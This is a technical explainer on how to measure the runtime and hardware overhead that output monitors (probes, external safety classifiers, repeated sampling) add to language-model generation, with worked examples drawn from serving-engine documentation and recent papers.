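# Measuring the Runtime Cost of Monitoring Language Model Outputs Relative to Generation Time

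## How a model generates text and what a monitor adds

A language model can write falsehoods or harmful instructions as fluently as anything else, so developers add monitors, which are checks that score its output. A monitor can be a formula, a small classifier or another language model. Each one takes extra time and hardware, and the amount depends largely on which of the original model's computations it can reuse.

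### From prompt to answer

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens before the model runs. The model then represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old. The lists are called activations, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

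A language model generates text in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The second, decoding, adds one token per forward pass, and each new token becomes the input to the next pass. A 200-token answer therefore needs the prefill and 199 decoding steps.

Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of the open-source serving engine vLLM, that prefill and decoding load a graphics processor (GPU) differently. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed usually limits it. A decoding step has to fetch all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to compute one token for a user, so memory speed limits it and much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity stands idle.

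Decoding would be slower still if the model reprocessed the whole text at every step. In each layer a token draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention, which needs two stored vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. The engine keeps these in GPU memory as the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one request as

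2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), D the length of each head's vectors, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. A typical model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, eight such heads and vectors of length 128, and stores each number in two bytes. That comes to 320 KiB per token. A request with an 800-token prompt and a 200-token answer ends up holding about 310 MiB.

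Each decoding step must fetch the model's weights, so engines group requests from many users into a batch that shares the fetch. One step then produces one token for every request that is decoding. With continuous batching, the engine can add and remove requests between steps, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. In Gordic's simplified model, which assumes short texts, a step takes nearly as long for one request as for ten, up to a saturation point. Past that point, arithmetic limits the speed, and step time grows roughly in proportion to batch size. Larger batches raise the server's total output, but eventually each user waits longer for each token.

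Memory often limits the batch size. *PipeMax* (2026) reports that 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each need about 133 GB of KV cache on Qwen3-32B, far more than one GPU holds. When the cache fills up, the engine interrupts some running requests and frees their memory, and *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that these requests must recompute or reload what they lost before they can resume. A monitor that sits in GPU memory therefore reduces the number of requests that fit, even while it is idle. For example, a server with 100 GiB left for the KV cache of the 70-billion-parameter model can hold 327 requests of 1,000 tokens. If a monitor's weights take up 10 GiB of that space, the server can hold 294.

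### Timing an answer

The definitions below follow *Metrics*, the documentation for NVIDIA's load-testing tool, except for p99 latency, which is a general statistical term. The right-hand column applies the definitions to a single 200-token answer.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | From sending the request to receiving the first token | 0.5 s |
| Time per output token | (Total latency − time to first token) ÷ (output tokens − 1) | 30 ms |
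| Total latency | From sending the request to receiving the last token | 0.5 s + 199 × 30 ms = 6.47 s |
| Throughput | Tokens or requests that the server completes per second, across all users | 1,546 tokens, or 7.7 answers, per second if 50 such answers run side by side |
| p99 latency | The delay that 99% of measurements do not exceed | 8 s, if the 990th fastest of 1,000 answers takes 8 s |

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, sets the half-second and 30-millisecond limits for interactive use of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its limits for ordinary online services are 2 seconds and 100 milliseconds, at which the same answer would take 21.9 seconds.

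Published timings need care because the same term can cover different intervals. NVIDIA's time to first token includes any wait in the server's queue. vLLM's *Per-Request Metrics* measures it from when the engine schedules the request and lists queue time separately. vLLM's *Metrics*, which covers the same engine's server-wide statistics, measures it from the request's arrival. On a busy server, the two vLLM figures can differ widely for the same answer.

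"Generation time" is easy to misread when measuring a monitor's overhead. NVIDIA and vLLM both use it for the time from the first token to the last, which is 5.97 seconds in the example. For measuring overhead, it should cover the whole time the monitored model takes to produce its answer with no monitor running, including prompt processing, which is 6.47 seconds. The half-second difference is a larger share of the total for short answers. At the same speeds, a 73-token summary, the average length in the MLCommons test set, takes 2.66 seconds by the broad meaning and 2.16 by the narrow one.

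Averages can also hide the delay a monitor adds. In a cascade, a fast monitor scores all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a slower one. If 2% of answers trigger a second check that takes two seconds, mean latency rises by 40 milliseconds. If the answers otherwise take equally long, p99 latency rises by the full two seconds. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an expired Internet-Draft with work-in-progress status, Gaikwad (2026) asks for at least 1,000 measurements before anyone reports a p99.

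### Four kinds of monitor

Some monitors need only the probabilities that the model already computed to choose each token. If the chosen token had a low probability, or if the model spread its probability over many candidates, the model may be guessing. The monitor adds a short calculation per token, plus the work of extracting the probabilities. Extraction is easy to overlook because, for example, vLLM's load-testing tool doesn't request log-probabilities by default, so a baseline run with default settings leaves that work out. A probability monitor can also include a trained part. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares its method with MULI, a toxicity detector that applies a classifier of about 130,000 parameters to the model's scores for the first output token.

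A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in one activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GATEWATCH* that the model computes these activations anyway, so a probe can require much less computation than a second language model. Reading one layer at the last token takes little computation, but a probe that covers every layer and every token does more arithmetic and may have to store data from one token to the next.

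Some probes first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents them as thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. In Spanioli and David's tests on Google's Gemma-2-9B, a full autoencoder probe for one layer took about 113 MiB, and probes for all 42 layers took 4.6 GiB. Estimating the resources a probe needs therefore requires knowing what it reads and how the activations are processed first.

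An external classifier is a separate model that processes the finished text without reusing any of the monitored model's computation, so it needs its own weights, forward passes and usually KV cache. This can take a lot of memory. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured a peak of 6.5 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model with no monitor, at most 7.0 GB with any of their probes attached, and 22.8 GB when Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, screened the prompts first. The added 16 GB would hold the KV cache of about fifty of the 1,000-token requests described above.

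The classifier can process a 200-token answer in parallel, as a prompt, while the monitored model had to generate it one token at a time. The classifier then needs to generate only about one token for its verdict. This reduces the time that monitoring adds, but much of the advantage disappears if the classifier starts over for every check. A classifier that rereads the answer from the beginning after every 20 tokens processes 1,100 tokens instead of 200, and one that rereads it after every token processes 20,100, not counting the user's prompt. If the classifier keeps its KV cache between checks, it can read only the new tokens each time, but the cache occupies memory until the answer is finished.

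Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If a date or a name changes from one answer to the next, the model probably lacks that information. This method adds more generation, which is already the slow part. Five additional 200-token answers require decoding 1,000 more tokens.

Li and colleagues describe how parallel samples can share one copy of the prompt's KV cache, so that only the new tokens need their own space. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the five extra answers still need about 310 MiB, as much as one more complete request with its 800-token prompt. If the batch is well below saturation, the user may hardly notice a delay, since the extra answers decode alongside the original. On a full server, they take up capacity that other users' requests could have used. The answers must also be compared, and if another language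 model does this, its running time counts toward the monitoring time. All of this has to be timed outside the engine, because vLLM returns no per-request timings when a request asks for several answers.

### What a check covers and when it runs

A monitor can check each token, each claim or the whole answer. A claim is a short stretch of output that states one checkable idea. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. A 200-token answer might need 200 token checks, perhaps ten claim checks, or one check at the end. Checking claims requires an extra step, claim segmentation, to find where each claim begins and ends. This takes almost no time if a rule splits the text at full stops. It takes longer if a language model rewrites the answer as a list of separate claims, because the model has to generate text and may produce as many tokens as the original answer contained.

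Checking text in larger units means fewer checks, but the monitor may still have to follow every token, because a verdict on the whole text can depend on a signal that appeared for one token in the middle. Spanioli and David compared probes that read only the last token with probes that also recorded whether a feature had appeared anywhere earlier. Recording earlier features raised accuracy from 77.1% to 79.3% across 24 classification tasks, averaged over their probe designs.

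Overhead also depends on when the check runs. An inline check must finish before the model generates the next token or before the user sees the current one. If a 3-millisecond check runs inline on every token, the time per output token rises from 30 to 33 milliseconds and the example answer finishes 0.6 seconds late, an overhead ratio (extra time divided by generation time) of about 9%. The check can also delay other users' answers, because the engine advances a whole batch at each step and holding up one answer holds up the rest. vLLM's developers try to keep even their own statistics bookkeeping out of this inner loop and let it overlap with the GPU's work.

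An inline check on the whole answer can delay the first word by much longer than the check itself takes, because the server has to hold back every token until the verdict arrives. Gaikwad notes that when a response arrives all at once, the time to first token equals the total latency. In the example, a check of 0.1 seconds increases the total latency by less than 2%, but the user waits 6.57 seconds for the first word instead of half a second.

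An asynchronous check runs while generation continues. The reader sees tokens at the usual pace, and the monitor can stop the answer or flag it afterwards. However, at 30 milliseconds per token, a check that takes 150 milliseconds finishes only after five more tokens have been released. That delay may be tolerable for a false date in a history answer, but it is harder to accept when the tokens are the last line of a dangerous recipe or a command that a program executes immediately.

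An asynchronous check can use hardware that could serve other requests, even if it delays no one. If an operator runs an external classifier on one separate GPU for every four that serve the model, users wait no longer, but a fifth of the GPUs generate no answers. A monitor that shares the serving GPU uses some of that GPU's resources instead. Spanioli and David describe both options for sparse autoencoders, which compete with the KV cache for memory on the serving GPU but require activation transfers and additional computation on another device.

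A latency test on a quiet server will miss most of the monitor's effect on throughput, because the server has spare capacity to run the check. NVIDIA describes total throughput as rising with the number of simultaneous requests until they saturate the GPU. After that, any computation the monitor does on that GPU reduces the computation available to users.

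## Why the cost is stated as a share of generation time

A monitor that takes 100 milliseconds adds 1% to the time for an answer that takes 10 seconds to generate, but 20% for one that takes half a second. The overhead ratio combines monitoring time and generation time into one number. Researchers compute it in two ways, and the results can differ widely for the same monitor.

### Two forms of the overhead ratio

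The simpler form needs only the running time of each part:

monitor-time ratio = monitor's running time ÷ generation time.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2026) reports cost as a share of generation time for a method that flags doubtful claims based on the model's other candidate tokens. The figure is the method's running time divided by the model's generation time, averaged over all the samples, models and languages in the paper.

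The other form compares two complete runs:

paired ratio = (time with the monitor − time without it) ÷ time without it.

*AERIC* (2026), which introduces a monitor for harmful dialogue, takes this approach. It tests Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, with and without monitors attached. In these tests, the model alone took 1.21 seconds on average to answer a set of 32 harmful prompts, and monitors added between 2.34% and 216.74%. Generation continued up to the same 64-token limit whatever the monitor found, because a monitor that cut answers short would appear to save time.

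The paired ratio measures the extra time a monitor adds, as an overhead ratio should. The monitor-time ratio matches it only if the model and the monitor never run at the same time and neither slows the other down. These conditions nearly hold when the monitor checks a finished answer that the server holds back until the verdict arrives.

When the two overlap, the monitor-time ratio is too high. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for a classifier that checks an answer one sentence-sized chunk at a time. Let T be generation time, M the number of chunks, D the time per check and C the time the model needs to generate one chunk. If the model pauses for every check, the answer takes T + M × D. If it keeps generating while the classifier works, the answer takes

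T + (M − 1) × max(0, D − C) + D.

A check then delays the answer only if it takes longer than generating the next chunk, except for the last check, which always adds its full time because no chunk follows it. The average answer in *SentGuard* has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds per token, the model needs 300 milliseconds for each chunk and 4.8 seconds for the answer. The 16 checks take 576 milliseconds, a monitor-time ratio of 12%, but they delay the answer by only 36 milliseconds, a paired ratio of 0.75%. At 2 milliseconds per token, the model generates chunks faster than the classifier can check them. The answer takes 320 milliseconds to generate and the checks add another 276, so the paired ratio is 86% and the monitor-time ratio is 180%.

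These formulas assume that the classifier doesn't slow the model down. If the two compete for the same resources, the monitor-time ratio can be too low. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, timed two hallucination detectors separately and then ran both at once on two GPUs in one machine. The joint run took 1.33 times as long as expected from the separate timings, even though each detector had its own GPU. A monitor and the model it checks can slow each other down in the same way.

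Attaching a monitor can also force the engine into a slower mode. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that runs probes inside serving engines. In vLLM, the library works only with CUDA graphs turned off. These graphs are recordings of GPU operations that the engine replays without going back through the Python code, so a replay would skip the probes. Timing the probe alone misses any slowdown from turning the graphs off, and so does a paired test whose baseline run also has them off. The baseline should therefore use the settings an operator would choose without a monitor.

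The paired ratio is noisy because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers that both vary from run to run. Khatri attached eight inline probes to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. The probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond decoding step, but the speed of the unmonitored model varied by about 5% between runs, and several monitored configurations ran faster than the baseline. If every run varies by 5%, a 2.7% difference reaches twice its standard error after about 28 runs with the monitor and 28 without. Khatri did three of each and claims no overhead figure from the comparison. Timing the check itself is more informative for a fast inline check, but only the paired test measures the actual delay when a check overlaps with generation or shares its hardware.

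### What the division cancels

Suppose the monitor does an amount of work M, the model does an amount G, and the machine completes s units of work per second. The monitor-time ratio is then

(M ÷ s) ÷ (G ÷ s) = M ÷ G.

Expressing monitoring time as a share of generation time removes the effect of machine speed. Hardware that is twice as fast halves both times and doesn't change the ratio, so a ratio from one laboratory is more useful to another than a time in milliseconds.

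Dividing by generation time only approximately cancels the effect of hardware speed, because memory speed usually limits decoding, while a classifier that reads a whole answer at once depends more on arithmetic speed. On a new GPU with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed, a check that used to take 2% of generation time might take 1%. Reports of the ratio should therefore name the hardware.

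If monitoring and generation are timed on different machines, the machines' speeds don't cancel at all. Dentan and colleagues also tested claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which uses a second language model to check whether the alternatives to each chosen word would contradict it. At comparable accuracy, CCP's overhead was 46% on NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPUs and up to 369% on an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for personal computers. Most of this eightfold difference comes from the processors. Their own method had an overhead of 5.6%, also on the Apple chip. A mixed ratio like this can still help an operator who plans to run the monitor on a CPU next to the model's GPU, but the figure would change with a different CPU.

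Even two GPUs of the same type can give different timings. Rathmayr and colleagues propose a monitor that passes a finished answer, along with the question and the source documents, through a separate "observer" model and then applies a probe to the observer's activations. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, this took 60 milliseconds per answer on an A100. Asking the same observer directly whether the sources supported the answer took 41 milliseconds on another A100, which they rented, although both methods need just one forward pass.

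In their results table, they mark the 41 milliseconds as not comparable with the rest of the column, along with the 131 milliseconds for MiniCheck, a verifier they timed on a GTX 1080, a gaming card from 2016. A reader who missed the marks would conclude that asking the observer takes a third less time than probing it. Overhead ratios can't be calculated from the table in any case, because the test set came with finished answers and nobody timed their generation.

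The inputs have to match as well. On the 2,700 answers in the main test, the 3-billion-parameter observer was faster than a competing detector, LettuceDetect-large, taking 60 milliseconds compared with 81. On a larger collection that included many shorter texts, the observer was slower, averaging 49 milliseconds compared with the detector's 37.

The amount of hardware matters too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reduced the output of a four-GPU server by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about a fifth lower than with no monitor.

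### The same check on a slow and a fast model

If a check takes 1 millisecond per token and the model waits for it each time, the overhead is 2.5% for a model that needs 40 milliseconds per token and 20% for one that needs 5 milliseconds. Ignoring prompt processing, a 200-token answer takes 8 seconds on the slow model and 1 second on the fast one, and the check adds 0.2 seconds to both. On a full server where the whole batch waits for the check, serving the same traffic takes 2.5% more GPUs with the slow model and 20% more with the fast one.

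In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) built external classifiers that score an answer after every token. They timed them on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with the same software as the models they were to monitor. The smallest classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per token. That is 24% of the 9.8 milliseconds that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took to generate a token, and 2.4% of the 99.2 milliseconds that the 70-billion-parameter version took. The largest classifier took 9.5 milliseconds per token, which is 97% of the smaller model's generation time and 9.6% of the larger model's.

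Kavumba and colleagues use these ratios of monitor time to generation time to judge whether a classifier can keep up while generation continues. Below 100%, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token is due. Between 100% and 200%, roughly one more token reaches the reader before the verdict does. The ratios compare waiting times, though, so they don't account for the larger model running on two GPUs. The smallest classifier used only about 1.2% as much GPU time as the model.

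### Other denominators

Many published figures use a denominator other than generation time. The table compares five denominators for the 3-millisecond inline check described earlier, which adds 0.6 seconds to a 6.47-second answer. The times for the competing monitor, the earlier safeguard and the typical answer are invented.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 0.6 ÷ 6.47 | 9.3% |
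| Total time with the fastest competing monitor, which adds 0.5 s | (7.07 − 6.97) ÷ 6.97 | 1.4% |
| Time of an earlier safeguard, which added 3 s | 0.6 ÷ 3 | 20%, or "five times cheaper" |
| A typical answer, assumed to take 20 s | 0.6 ÷ 20 | 3% |
| Model and monitor together | 0.6 ÷ 7.07 | 8.5% |

In the original test of CCP, *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) used the fastest competing method as the baseline, one that only combines probabilities the model has already computed. On 100 biographies, generation and scoring together took 18.5 seconds with the baseline and 20.1 seconds with CCP, which the paper reports as an 8% increase. Because the baseline takes little longer than generation alone, using it as the denominator barely distorts the percentage. A slower baseline would distort it more,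 as the table shows. A bigger problem is that the 8% leaves out the time GPT-4 took to split the biographies into claims, a step that *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2025) puts at 100% of generation time or more.

Comparing a safeguard with an earlier one shows progress, but not how much compute the new one still adds to generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, reports a 100-fold reduction in compute compared with another classifier. If the other classifier used 50% as much compute as generation, the new system uses 0.5%, and if it used 5%, the new one uses 0.05%.

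*Exstill* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its safeguards use roughly 1% of compute. That share includes monitors that run in the background and delay nobody, and it doesn't show how long a server holds back tokens. The percentage also depends on whether the total includes the monitor's own compute. The difference is small for a monitor that uses little compute, but a monitor that uses as much as the model has an overhead of 100% relative to the model and accounts for only 50% of the combined total.

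An assumed generation time can change the calculated share the most. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* introduces HaluGate, which compares answers with data the model retrieved through tools such as databases. One small classifier flags prompts whose answers need a factual check. After generation, a second marks unsupported words and a third checks whether the data contradict them. The three classifiers run on a CPU and together add 76 to 162 milliseconds, which the developers call negligible next to typical generation times of 5 to 30 seconds.

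The overhead is under 4% for a 5-second answer and under 1% for a 30-second one, but 8 to 16% for a 1-second answer. Short answers are common in this kind of use. The developers' example is a single sentence about the height and age of the Eiffel Tower. With half a second for the prompt and 30 milliseconds per token, a 20-token answer takes 1.07 seconds.

HaluGate's times are also approximate. The 76 milliseconds is the sum of the parts' median times, and the 162 is the sum of their 99th percentiles. The whole pipeline's 99th percentile would be lower unless the parts tended to be slow on the same requests. But the second classifier takes longer on longer inputs, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000. The language model also takes longer to process a prompt of that length, so only timing both on the same requests would show how the ratio changes.

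### Slow baselines, noticeable delays and closed models

The slower a model generates text, the smaller a monitor's share of generation time, so developers could lower the share by leaving the model poorly optimised. Khatri's 2.7% comes from probes that take 1.28 milliseconds, compared with a 47-millisecond step on a laptop. The library runs its probes on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. If a GPU shortened the step to 5 milliseconds, the probes would still take 1.28 milliseconds, or 26% of the step, not counting the time to copy activations to the CPU. Khatri warns that the share would be larger on a GPU but doesn't say how much larger.

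The remedy is to use a baseline model that someone would actually deploy and to publish its time per token, so that others can recalculate the ratio for a faster model. A model that is slow because it is large is a fair baseline. Users of a 70-billion-parameter model already wait about 100 milliseconds per token, so another 2.4 milliseconds makes little difference to them or to the operator.

Another objection to using a percentage is that users notice the absolute delay. An overhead of 1% on a one-minute answer is 0.6 seconds, which anyone can notice if it comes before the first word. The cyber-misuse probe held back every token until its score arrived. When it shared a GPU with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and neither change could have been calculated from the other.

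This is a good reason to report absolute times alongside the ratio, but they can't replace it. Hardware costs depend on the share of capacity that a monitor takes up, and a 4.8% loss of output means buying about 5% more GPUs, however short each delay is. Milliseconds per answer are also hard to interpret without knowing the answer's length and which machine was used. Kavumba and colleagues publish both the ratio, which they consider more relevant to whether a classifier keeps pace, and the milliseconds, which they consider useful as a direct measure of its running time.

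This share is harder to measure for closed models. The response time of a commercial model accessed over the internet includes network delay, time in the provider's queue and slowdowns from other customers' requests. The tester doesn't know which GPUs produced the answer, and the provider may already be running monitors, so there may be no unmonitored baseline. Dividing the running time of one's own monitor by the provider's response time therefore compares times measured under different and partly unknown conditions. A customer can still use the result to estimate how much longer users will wait for a checked answer from that service, but not how much computation the monitor needs relative to the model.

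An outsider can estimate a monitor's relative overhead by timing an open-weight model of similar size on the same GPU as the monitor, then reporting the overhead for a range of generation speeds. A check that takes 1 millisecond per token would add 2.5% at a generation time of 40 milliseconds per token, 10% at 10 milliseconds and 20% at 5 milliseconds. The provider can measure the overhead more accurately because it has the hardware and the real traffic. Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated its overhead from the number of tokens in 1,000 sampled exchanges with Claude, without timing either the model or the classifiers.

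## Operation counts and timings of single steps

Counting arithmetic operations can give an estimate of a monitor's overhead from the sizes of the monitor and the model, without running either. Timing a single step of each takes a little more work and often gives a very different estimate.

### Counting operations

A forward pass uses nearly every weight once per token, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and N then counts only that part.) Attention adds work that grows with the length of the text. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use the formula

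operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × L × S × d,

where L is the number of layers, S the number of tokens in the text so far and d the width of the attention vectors. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term comes to 1.3 billion operations at 1,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 140 billion from the first. At 100,000 tokens it reaches 131 billion, and an estimate that leaves it out is too low by almost half.

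A linear probe also needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads a vector of width d from each of L layers, that makes 2Ld operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models, works this out for a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832, or about 377,000 operations.

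A small external classifier, Gemma 3 4B, needs 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

However, the assumed dimensions are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives 666,624 operations, 77% more than the published figure. The older Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, but its width is 4,608. The assumed width of 4,096 may come from multiplying the number of attention heads by the length of each head's vectors, which is 32 × 128 in both models. The correction doesn't affect the argument, since the classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe.

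Dividing each count by the monitored model's 54 billion operations per token gives the overhead ratio. The corrected probe adds about 0.001%, and the classifier adds about 15% if it reads each token only once.

### Checking every token or every paragraph

A count this small is a poor guide to running time, as measurements in *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) show. The paper's monitor is for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and sometimes get stuck in a loop. Each time the model finishes a paragraph, a classifier estimates whether it has started to repeat itself. If so, the software cuts the repetition and prompts the model to find a clearer solution.

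The classifier is a single fully connected layer that turns one activation vector, the output of the model's last layer, into one score. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the vector has 3,584 numbers, so a classifier call needs 7,168 multiplications and additions. The model needs about 14 billion of these operations for each token, two million times as many, but a classifier call still takes an eighth as long as a model step.

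| Model size | Vector width | One model step | One classifier call | Overhead if run on every token | Overhead if run every 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 31.52 ms | 4.96 ms | 15.7% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 39.16 ms | 4.95 ms | 12.6% | 0.40% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 41.12 ms | 4.95 ms | 12.0% | 0.38% |

The last two columns follow from a short formula. Suppose the model takes time T per token and waits after every k tokens for a check of length c. Generating the k tokens takes k × T and the check adds c, so

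overhead ratio = c ÷ (k × T).

Xie and colleagues use this formula to get 0.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They set k = 32 because the model's paragraphs average about 32 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems. The paragraphs don't need to be equally long, since the total checking time depends only on how many checks the answer needs. They call the result a theoretical estimate. They averaged the step times over five runs and didn't time complete answers with and without the classifier.

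The formula also gives the interval needed for a chosen overhead. To keep the 7-billion-parameter model's overhead at 1%, the classifier could run every 13 tokens. But a longer interval doesn't reduce the time spent on work done at every token. If the monitor also took half a millisecond per token to save activations, the overhead at k = 32 would be 1.7%, and no interval could bring it below 1.3%.

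Longer intervals also delay detection. *Word Salad Chopper* stops the model after two suspicious paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short. Two average paragraphs contain 64 tokens, which take about 2.5 seconds to generate. The delay matters less than it would for harmful content, since the software deletes the repetitions anyway.

The model times in the table are slow as well. The smallest model is about a fifth the size of the 7-billion-parameter one, but its step takes 80% as long, so fixed overhead probably accounts for most of both times. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports 11.78 milliseconds per step for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of the same size as the latter, on an NVIDIA H100. If the classifier call still took 5 milliseconds, it would add 42% to generation time when run on every token and 1.3% when run every 32 tokens.

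### Why a tiny check can take milliseconds

A GPU runs kernels, small programs that the CPU normally starts one at a time. Each launch takes time in the CPU's software and the GPU driver, however little the kernel computes. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports a launch time of about 30 microseconds. On the H100, a typical kernel in Qwen-2.5-7B computes for about 10 microseconds, so launching it takes longer than running it. On the slower L4, the same kernel computes for about 200 microseconds, so the launch time hardly matters.

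A linear probe might need three kernels, which would take about 90 microseconds to launch regardless of the input's width. That explains why the classifier's time doesn't grow with the vector's width, but not why it takes 5 milliseconds, which is long enough for about 165 launches. The rest of the time may come from Python code, data transfers or waiting.

The *Word Salad Chopper* classifiers could probably run much faster with a better implementation. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.69 milliseconds for a probe that reads all layers of Llama 3.3 70B. That probe reads 663,552 numbers, 162 times as many as the largest *Word Salad Chopper* classifier, and runs in a seventh of the time. The paper's probe for a much smaller model reads 59,392 numbers in 0.38 milliseconds, so eleven times the arithmetic takes less than twice as long.

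CUDA graphs avoid most launch overhead because, as *CoRun* (2026) explains, a whole sequence of kernels needs only one launch. They are especially useful in decoding, which consists of many short kernels, and *Foundry* (2026) reports noticeably slower decoding without them. In the Qwen tests, with a single request and 2,048 tokens of context, graphs shortened a step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds on the H100 and from 64.48 to 62.50 on the L4. An operator who turns graphs off to attach a probe therefore makes each step 26% longer on the H100 and 3% longer on the L4, not counting the probe's own computation.

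A probe that reads only the prompt may avoid this loss. According to *CoRun*, engines commonly use graphs for decoding but launch kernels individually during prefill, because prompt lengths vary too much to record a graph for each.

Operation counts also leave out the time a GPU spends fetching weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, the 4-billion-parameter classifier takes up 8 GB. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 TB per second, so fetching all the weights once takes at least 2.4 milliseconds. If the classifier reads a finished 200-token answer in one pass, it fetches the weights once. If it checks each token as it appears, it fetches them 200 times, which takes at least 480 milliseconds. Both approaches need about 1.6 trillion operations, which the GPU could do in under 2 milliseconds at full arithmetic speed.

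Batching many users' answers narrows the gap, and past the saturation point the operation count becomes a reasonable guide to running time again.

Copying data out of GPU memory adds another delay. This happens when a probe runs on the CPU or when a program compares a score with a threshold in Python. The amount of data is usually tiny. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 KB, which a link that carries 25 GB per second moves in about a third of a microsecond.

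Waiting for a value from the GPU takes longer than copying it. *PyTorch and CPU-GPU Synchronizations* explains that the CPU normally issues instructions to the GPU without waiting for earlier ones to finish. When the program needs a value from the GPU, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to compute it and can't queue more work in the meantime. The GPU may then sit idle until new instructions arrive. A timing of the probe's arithmetic doesn't include this idle time.

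### What step timings include

Khatri estimates the delay from an inline probe by multiplying the number of activations it reads per step by the time to capture and process each one. In the laptop tests with GPT-2, a probe that only computed the length of a vector took 24 microseconds per activation. A small neural network, which does about 250 times as much arithmetic, took 160 microseconds. Eight of these networks together take 1.28 milliseconds, which is the delay reported earlier for each 47-millisecond step.

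That figure covers only time spent inside the probes. Khatri makes no claim about GPUs, where copying would add time and the number of activations would grow with the batch. If the eight networks ran separately for each of 32 requests, the total would rise from 1.28 milliseconds to about 41, and all 32 users would have to wait.

Running a probe asynchronously avoids the wait only if the probe keeps up with decoding. Khatri slowed a probe to 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a decoding step. When the library could discard activations, generation ran at its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the tokens. When the library had to keep every activation, the median time to the last token rose from 2.96 to 5.96 seconds.

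The probe that Sun and colleagues timed runs once per request. It predicts from the prompt whether the model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the software then begins the model's answer with a sentence that matches the prediction. Across six models, reading the activations and running the probe took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues estimated the overhead at less than 1%, but they assumed typical generation times of 10 to 100 milliseconds for the prompt and 5 to 50 milliseconds per output token instead of measuring them on the six models.

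The percentage overhead depends on what the 0.69 milliseconds is compared with. It is 6.9% of a 10-millisecond prefill, but only 0.07% of the time for a 200-token answer at 5 milliseconds per token. Running the same probe on every token would add about 14% at that speed. The result supports a low overhead for one check per request, but is much weaker evidence about the overhead of continuous monitoring.

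For a monitor that processes activations in sequence, even the number of parameters is misleading. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) uses a classifier to judge whether a model's reasoning is valid from how its activations change from layer to layer. The classifier has 4.76 million parameters, 0.06% as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it monitors. But it runs once for each of the 32 layers at every token, so it performs about 1.9% as many operations as the model. When timed, the classifier took 10.5 milliseconds and the model took 64, a ratio of 16%.

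Damirchi and colleagues extracted all the activations first and then ran the classifier separately. They expect negligible overhead if the classifier runs inside the model's layers, but they haven't timed that version. Their 64 milliseconds is the time Llama takes to process an existing text in one pass. Generating the same text would take much longer, so 16% isn't an overhead ratio in the sense used here.

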